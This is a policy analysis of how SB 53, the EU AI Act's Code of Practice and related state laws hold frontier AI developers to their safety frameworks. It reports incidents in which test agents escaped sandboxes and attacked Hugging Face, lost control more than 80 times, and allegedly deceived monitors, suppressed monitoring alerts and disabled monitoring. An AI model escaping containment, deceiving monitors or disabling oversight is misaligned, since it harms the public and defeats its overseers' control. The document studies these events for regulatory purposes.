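Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Each penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a promised test and leaves it on the market for a hundred days, it might have committed one violation or a hundred. If it counts as one violation, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the duty covers, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue.

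### One skipped test under two frameworks

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework, "Before releasing any new model, we will run an uplift trial with novices and have our safety board review the results." It then finishes a model, but the trial would take six weeks and a competitor is about to launch. The company releases the model without the trial, and no harm results.

The company has still broken SB 53, because the law requires it to comply with its framework whether or not harm results. The attorney general would need the framework, the release date and evidence that the trial never took place, but wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that the trial would have found anything.

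If the company admits in its transparency report that there was no trial, it gives the attorney general evidence of a violation. If it claims there was one, it makes a false statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation, and it would struggle to claim good faith. It could also describe its other tests and leave out the trial, hoping that nobody compares the report with the framework. That might still count as misleading, and someone on the testing team may well report it.

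Now suppose the same company had written, "Before releasing a new model, we assess biological risk using methods we consider appropriate." It again skips the trial and instead spends an afternoon asking the model fifty biology questions. It releases the same model on the same date, with the same knowledge of the risk. This time it has complied, because it assessed the risk using a method it considered appropriate, and it can truthfully say so in its transparency report.

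A company that released the model with no assessment at all would break even the vague promise. The attorney general might also argue that an afternoon of questions was too feeble for anyone to have honestly thought it appropriate. But he would then be arguing about the company's state of mind and the quality of its science, whereas in the first case he only had to show that a trial was missing. The company with the vague promise therefore runs less legal risk for the same conduct, and companies will notice this when they next revise their frameworks.

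### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI hosting platform, for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The lawsuit is the first large test of whether California will use the courts against a frontier developer over safety, but it may not test SB 53.

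On the first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. SB 53 doesn't appear there or in the opening paragraphs. TheEUR-free penalty figure also suggests that the state isn't suing under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the amount for unfair competition and far below SB 53's maximum.

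So Bonta does not appear to be suing for SB 53's penalties. He may still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law when it breaches another statute. He could argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by breaking its framework, even if the complaint does not cite SB 53 on its first page. The opening does not rule out that argument.

In any case, his choice of laws is easy to understand, because he can seek only fines under SB 53 for a breach of a framework. Under the other two laws, he can ask a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 explicitly leaves remedies under existing law intact, so he doesn't have to commit to one route.

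The fines alone may not matter much. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one.

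OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

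He is right that other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is relevant to whether California is enforcing its laws even-handedly, and perhaps to what counts as an "unfair" practice in this industry. But it would not be a defence under SB 53, which holds each company to its own framework.

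The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

### Whether SB 53 reaches the July attack

SB 53 could apply to the attack through the reporting of critical safety incidents, the own-framework duty or the ban on false statements.

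The reporting duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results | California's opening allegations mention no theft of weights and no injury |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that materializes | An autonomous cyberattack is the right type of event, but the allegations come nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
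| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | There was a loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is California's best chance. According to the Associated Press, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI could answer that the agents were taking part in a test, and California could reply that the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. The court would then have to decide whether the episode showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. California might do better with a different episode. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress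 monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report most, or even any, of the 80 losses of control, because a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. California learned the number by investigating. A country whose authority relied only on companies' incident reports under a similar law might not have heard about any of these incidents.

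The duty to follow one's own framework is more promising because it doesn't require injury or a minimum amount of damage. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes such a failure if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework and dealt with catastrophic risks. It does not require the company to follow ordinary security rules kept elsewhere.

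What OpenAI's framework requires during development depends on whether a model has crossed the "High" or the "Critical" threshold. To prove a breach, California would have to show which threshold the tested models had crossed, what the framework required at that level, and what OpenAI failed to do. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The admission is damaging, but the lack of monitoring would breach the framework only if the framework had promised it.

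The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, even outside its framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its tests when it had neither. If so, SB 53 might apply. OpenAI could argue that it reasonably believed its statements, and also that they concerned ordinary security rather than the risk of mass casualties.

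After the attack, OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California law will require OpenAI to keep these promises if it writes them into its framework. If they remain in a blog post, California would have to show that they were false or misleading when OpenAI made them, which is much harder than showing that OpenAI later broke them.

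### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework, so it will mainly add a second enforcer of a similar standard. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country and skips a promised test could face enforcement in both states. This would matter most if one attorney general lacked the time to pursue the case or was unwilling to confront a major employer.

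California requires developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved with each model, but it doesn't require them to let anyone check whether they followed their frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

In the example of the skipped trial, an auditor who asked for the results would find that there were none, even if no employee came forward. This might happen up to a year after the release, and it would depend on which records the auditor could demand. An auditor would help less with the vaguer framework. The company would produce its fifty questions and the model's answers, and the auditor would have to report that the company had done what it promised.

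## The EU Code of Practice as a voluntary way to meet a legal duty

Under SB 53, companies are held to the safety frameworks they write themselves. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable models in the EU, regardless of what those companies have promised. Adopting a safety framework is one step towards meeting those duties.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The article does not specify how many tests a company should run, who should run them, or what result should make it stop.

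The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but companies must still comply with Article 55, and those that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

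The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code lets small companies report in less detail but doesn't exempt them. So a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which is exempt from SB 53's framework duty, would have duties in the EU once it offered such a model there.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were uneasy about the computing threshold. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider tests based on capabilities, and let companies contest the presumption quickly. A coalition that wrote a computing threshold into its entry condition would face the same problem.

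### What the framework must contain

The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, but severe risks belong to the one on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives its full text. A signatory with a model that poses systemic risk commits to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which must include:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter tests
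- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers
- the safeguards that each tier would call for
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model in a higher tier than any it has now
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for what
- how the company will update the framework

California doesn't ask for forecasts. Other governments could use them to prepare if, for example, a developer expected to reach its top risk tier for cyberattacks within a year. But developers give their forecasts to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and they can leave sensitive commercial information out of anything they publish.

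The Code's item on outsiders is weaker because a company can comply by writing that governments have no influence on its decisions, much as it could meet the Seoul commitments by stating that no outsiders were involved.

A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before offering the model in the EU. A company that notified the Commission on 3 May would have until 31 May to approve its framework, or earlier if it wanted to release the model before 14 June. After approving the framework, a signatory has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

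### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

Signatories must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

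Cohere left self-replication out of the framework it published after Seoul, but it has signed the Code, which lists self-replication as one way humans could lose control of a model. By signing, Cohere committed to setting risk tiers for loss of control if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, though it would not need a separate tier for self-replication.

A company chooses where its tiers lie, but it must base them on what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model hasn't reached. Most companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which may not be measurable enough to comply. A company might reply that the Code allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical". The AI Office could answer that this flexibility applies to estimates of harm, and that a tier has to be something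 a test can detect.

The Code's rule on stopping is much firmer than California's. Signatories may develop, offer or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. Otherwise they must take the necessary steps, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and assess the risks again before proceeding. Signatories therefore have a condition for halting development even if their own frameworks lack one.

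Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision in writing to a regulator. Unlike California's attorney general, this regulator has grounds to call a threshold too lenient.

### What the AI Office receives

Before offering a model in the EU, a signatory must write a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report covers the test results, the safeguards and their limits, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a company claims that its model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, the AI Office can read some of the model's answers and ask for more.

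The company may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

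The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. For OpenAI or Anthropic, those would mainly be American laws, so the US government could keep parts of a report from the AI Office.

The public may see much less than in California, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could comply with the Code without publishing a framework that METR could list. Other members of a coalition would then have to ask the AI Office whether Mistral's framework was good, and the Act's confidentiality rules would limit what the Office could tell them.

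### Outside evaluators

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires companies to have the model tested by outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also get enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

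A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception makes sense while few organizations can do the work, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer terms that good evaluators would turn down.

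After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

These evaluators test the model, not the company's conduct. They might find that a model helps novices make a pathogen but not learn that the company skipped a step in its framework. Illinois will have auditors look for such lapses, whereas the Code leaves this to the company. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must review whether it has followed its framework, record any breaches and the reasons for them, and plan how to avoid more. The chapter doesn't expressly require the company to send this review to the AI Office, but the office can ask for evidence of adherence, and the company's own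 list of breaches could be excellent evidence.

### Changes and incidents

When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It doesn't need the office's permission, but the framework must remain state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. A company that loosened a threshold because its competitors had done so might comply with California's law, but it would struggle to meet the Code's standard.

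Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, and run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

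The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day category doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face fits it much better than it fits any of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. But the Code might not have revealed most of the 80-odd occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. Its deadlines apply only to the listed incidents, and an agent that escapes without doing serious damage is at most a "near miss". A near miss can oblige a company to update its Model Report, but only if it materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable.

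According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers.

### The skipped test under EU rules

The table shows how the main parts of the chapter divide between minimum content and the company's choice.

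| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four named risks in every full assessment | Which further risks it considers systemic |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier lies |
| Going ahead | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | What counts as acceptable, with reasons |
| Tests | Rigorous, state of the art and partly open-ended | Which methods, such as uplift trials or sets of questions |
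| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Which evaluators |
| Safety mitigations | Robust enough against attempts to get around them | Which ones |

The company in the earlier example, which spent an afternoon asking its model fifty biology questions, complied with California law because its framework promised only methods it considered appropriate. If it had signed the Code, it would have to defend those questions as a rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluation and explain why no outsiders took part. It would almost certainly fail, and the vague wording of its framework would not help.

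The case of the company that promised an uplift trial and skipped it is harder. The Code mentions uplift studies only as one possible method, so other good tests could satisfy its evaluation rules. But signatories also commit to implementing the processes in their frameworks, so the company departed from the Code by skipping the trial. It could answer that the Code is voluntary and that its other tests met Article 55 anyway. If the Commission accepted this, the company would have broken its own framework without breaking EU law.

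An entry condition that literally required an own-framework duty might therefore exclude the EU, even though EU rules require better testing than California's. This is another case of the problem of equivalent laws, and it affects the largest market a coalition could hope to include.

### Who has signed and what it changes

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

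xAI signed the safety and security chapter alone. The Commission says that it will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means". Meta has not signed any of it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's list, which may lag behind new signatures, also has none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba.

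Staying out of the Code doesn't release Meta from Article 55. If it offers a model with systemic risk, it has to convince the Commission with its own documents, such as its published framework, test results and security arrangements. It may use different methods from those in the Code if they meet the same legal duties, but in practice the Code is likely to influence what the Commission considers adequate. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". This is a practising lawyer's reading, and it goes somewhat further than the Commission's own page, which refers to other methods of proving compliance with the Act.

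The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, because they know in advance what evidence it will accept. Signing also gives the Commission more precise commitments to check, since it is easier to prove that a company missed a five-day deadline than that it failed to reduce a systemic risk adequately. The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, and a company that signs the Code and ignores it still risks a fine under the Act.

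### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before the duties took effect comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This longer deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the safety chapter named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Their successors get no extra time, so the longer deadline matters less with each new release.

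According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In serious cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. SB 53 has nothing comparable and authorizes no inspections.

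The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 200 to implement the Act, half of them in the AI Safety unit. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. Without them, it would depend heavily on the companies' own accounts.

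The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set, whose recipients the Commission didn't name, concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. If Mondaq is right about this division, the widely reported figure of 30 requests is a poor measure of how vigorously the EU is enforcing its safety rules.

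In October the Commission turned to the summer's attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

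KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no findings of a breach or fines under these rules.

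California has fewer powers under SB 53 but had already taken OpenAI to court, though apparently under older laws. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years", and the regulator has spent most of that period asking questions.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

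The incidents happened during tests, and they have exposed a disagreement about whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not yet offered to anyone. Some lawyers doubt that it does. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

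The Commission rejects this. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment could get around the exemptions for research.

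The Code supports the Commission to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to assessing risks along "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code counts a company's internal use of a model as use. They would look inconsistent if they now argued that risks during testing were outside the Commission's authority. But a voluntary code can't extend an Act passed by the EU's legislature, and a court might well side with the companies.

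Timing raises another difficulty. The attacks took place before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not impose fines until that date. Its case would be easier if it could point to something the companies did, or failed to do, after that date.

If the Act covers only models on the market, the EU has the same weakness as other market countries, because the Act would not apply to a dangerous model that a company trains but never sells.

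### What a breach could cost

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Take a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue. Its maximum fine in the EU would be:

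$40 billion × 0.03 = $1.2 billion

In California, a single violation of SB 53 would cost the company at most $1 million, or 0.0025% of its revenue. The attorney general would have to prove 1,200 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to reach the EU's figure. Even if he could treat each of 80 losses of control as a separate violation, the total would be $80 million, or 0.2% of revenue.

This difference in penalties could affect whether a company skips a test. If a six-week delay would cost the company $200 million in sales, a $1 million penalty gives it little reason to wait. A 20% chance of a $1.2 billion fine has an expected cost of $240 million, so waiting would be cheaper if the company expected the Commission to impose the maximum. It may not expect that, because the Commission has yet to fine anyone for breaching Article 55. But the Commission fined Google €890 million under the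 Digital Markets Act in July 2026, so American companies can't assume it would avoid large fines.

### A duty that follows the market

The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with questions from Brussels in the autumn, even though the United States had passed no matching law and joined no agreement. Chinese companies also received requests in August, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

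For a coalition, this means that some American developers would be under a legal duty even if the United States stayed outside. (Whether the EU or a member state such as France would make the promise to the coalition is a separate question.)

A company's home government can still obstruct EU oversight. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official conceded this could happen again. The AI Office can legally evaluate models, but not one that the US government has forbidden the company to share. The US can also retaliate. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

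A developer can also choose not to offer a model in Europe. It would lose European customers, but on the narrower reading of the Act it would not have to give the AI Office a framework or a Model Report for that model, even if a failure during testing in California could cause damage in Europe.

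## How companies write frameworks once the law can enforce them

A company that wants less legal exposure doesn't have to leave a market. It can also promise less. This is the main objection to binding developers to their own frameworks, and it depends on four claims:

1. The law penalizes a company for breaking promises that it chose to make.
2. The company can choose to make fewer promises, or vaguer ones.
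3. A breach is costly enough to influence that choice.
4. Firm promises do some good, so the public loses something when companies withdraw them.

If all four are true, a country could pass an own-framework duty and end up with worse frameworks than it had before.

### The separate documents companies write for the law

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework". Anthropic and OpenAI already had well-known safety policies, but each has written a separate document to serve as its framework under the law.

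Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The announcement mentions no condition for halting development, and SB 53 doesn't require one.

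OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI has to follow the document in California, and the document names neither New York nor Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* is therefore slightly off in describing it as a voluntary structure designed to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's framework duty begins only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Still, the three states' laws are similar enough that one document may eventually serve for all of them.

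OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. It said the new document applies "relevant parts" of that framework.

| Matter | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | No deployment of a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
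| Development | A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development | No express rule on halting; OpenAI "may" approve further development if the risk is acceptable |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |

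The legal document covers more risks and smaller disasters because the laws require it to, but it commits OpenAI to less when a model turns out to be dangerous. Its top two tiers for biological weapons repeat the definitions of "High" and "Critical" almost word for word but omit the rule on safeguards during development.

Much of the remaining text would be hard to enforce. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, and "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments. Its statement that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out describes only its past practice. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised that in such a case "we will act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, which a regulator could hold it to.

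To claim that OpenAI broke its framework before the July attack on Hugging Face, California would therefore have to start from the Frontier Governance Framework rather than from the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. That document might still support the claim. In a table of security measures, OpenAI writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limited access to the outside. That is hard to reconcile with agents that reached the open internet. OpenAI could answer that the sentence appears under insider threats and describes a default, not a guarantee.

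California could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework SB 53 requires, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court appears to have ruled on whether a company can protect its firmer promises from enforcement by keeping them in a second document. SB 53's ban on false statements applies to the voluntary policies, but a broken promise isn't necessarily a false statement.

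Neither law requires a compliance document to be vague. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws on the EU Code and SB 53. It has the developer run a set of lighter tests each time "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. One of its risk tiers applies to models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR doesn't claim that the template makes models safe enough, or that it would recommend this text without regulation, but companies could already adopt similar wording.

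So when a law like SB 53 arrives, companies can keep their ambitious promises by moving them to a document that the law might not enforce. This weakens the claim that such a law makes companies drop good promises, but it also means that the law enforces the less demanding text.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can promise less, and Anthropic did so in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

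Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommended safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training or deploying without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises not to | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
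| Safeguards for more capable models | Set standards, some still to be written | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to all developers |
| Information about risk | Anthropic publishes key materials on its tests and deployments | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Future safety work | Anthropic will specify safeguards before it trains or deploys a model that needs them | Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of goals that "are not hard commitments" |

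Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their efforts, and will delay until it can do so. Neither promise applies when one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest.

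If a coalition of all the countries with leading developers enforced strong safeguards, and Anthropic had good evidence of this, the company would again be promising to delay. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
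- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which calls its own top standard for securing model weights "currently not possible".

It also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

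SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic removed the pledge from its voluntary policy, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change. Anthropic didn't give the law as a reason, and listed it among the developments that its policy had helped to inform. The company had already designated another document as its framework under SB 53, so removing the pledge would have done little to reduce its exposure to fines.

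Anthropic had already begun loosening parts of the policy before California passed the law. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can replicate on their own to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Two months later it decided that its current security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It also made the policy stricter in places, for example by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

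Competition and the difficulty of testing are enough to explain the change. SB 53 may also have played a part, since a company worried about liability might not admit it.

### What breaking a promise costs

A company can easily break a precise promise, as Anthropic's experience shows. Anthropic reported that a 2024 review found it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company considered the risk minimal and said the delay had made the tests better. If its framework under a law like SB 53 had included such a deadline, the delay would have been a breach. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months, although no such law was in force.

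Suppose that a company has a 10% chance of missing a promised test, and that every missed test leads to the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. As an illustration, the expected cost of making the promise is:

$1 million × 0.10 = $100,000

For companies large enough to come under SB 53's framework duty, this is too little by itself to explain rewriting a framework.

But a missed test could also lead to a lawsuit and a court order. Suppose the lawsuit costs $10 million to defend, and the court delays a release by six weeks, which costs $200 million in sales. The illustration then becomes:

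($1 million + $10 million + $200 million) × 0.10 = $21.1 million

A company would take that cost seriously, but almost all of it comes from the court order, which California's attorney general would have to seek under laws other than SB 53. If only one missed test in five led to such a case, the expected cost would fall to about $4.2 million.

EU fines could be much larger than any of these sums, but vague wording protects companies less against them. Vague wording helps most under laws like California's, where the fines are small.

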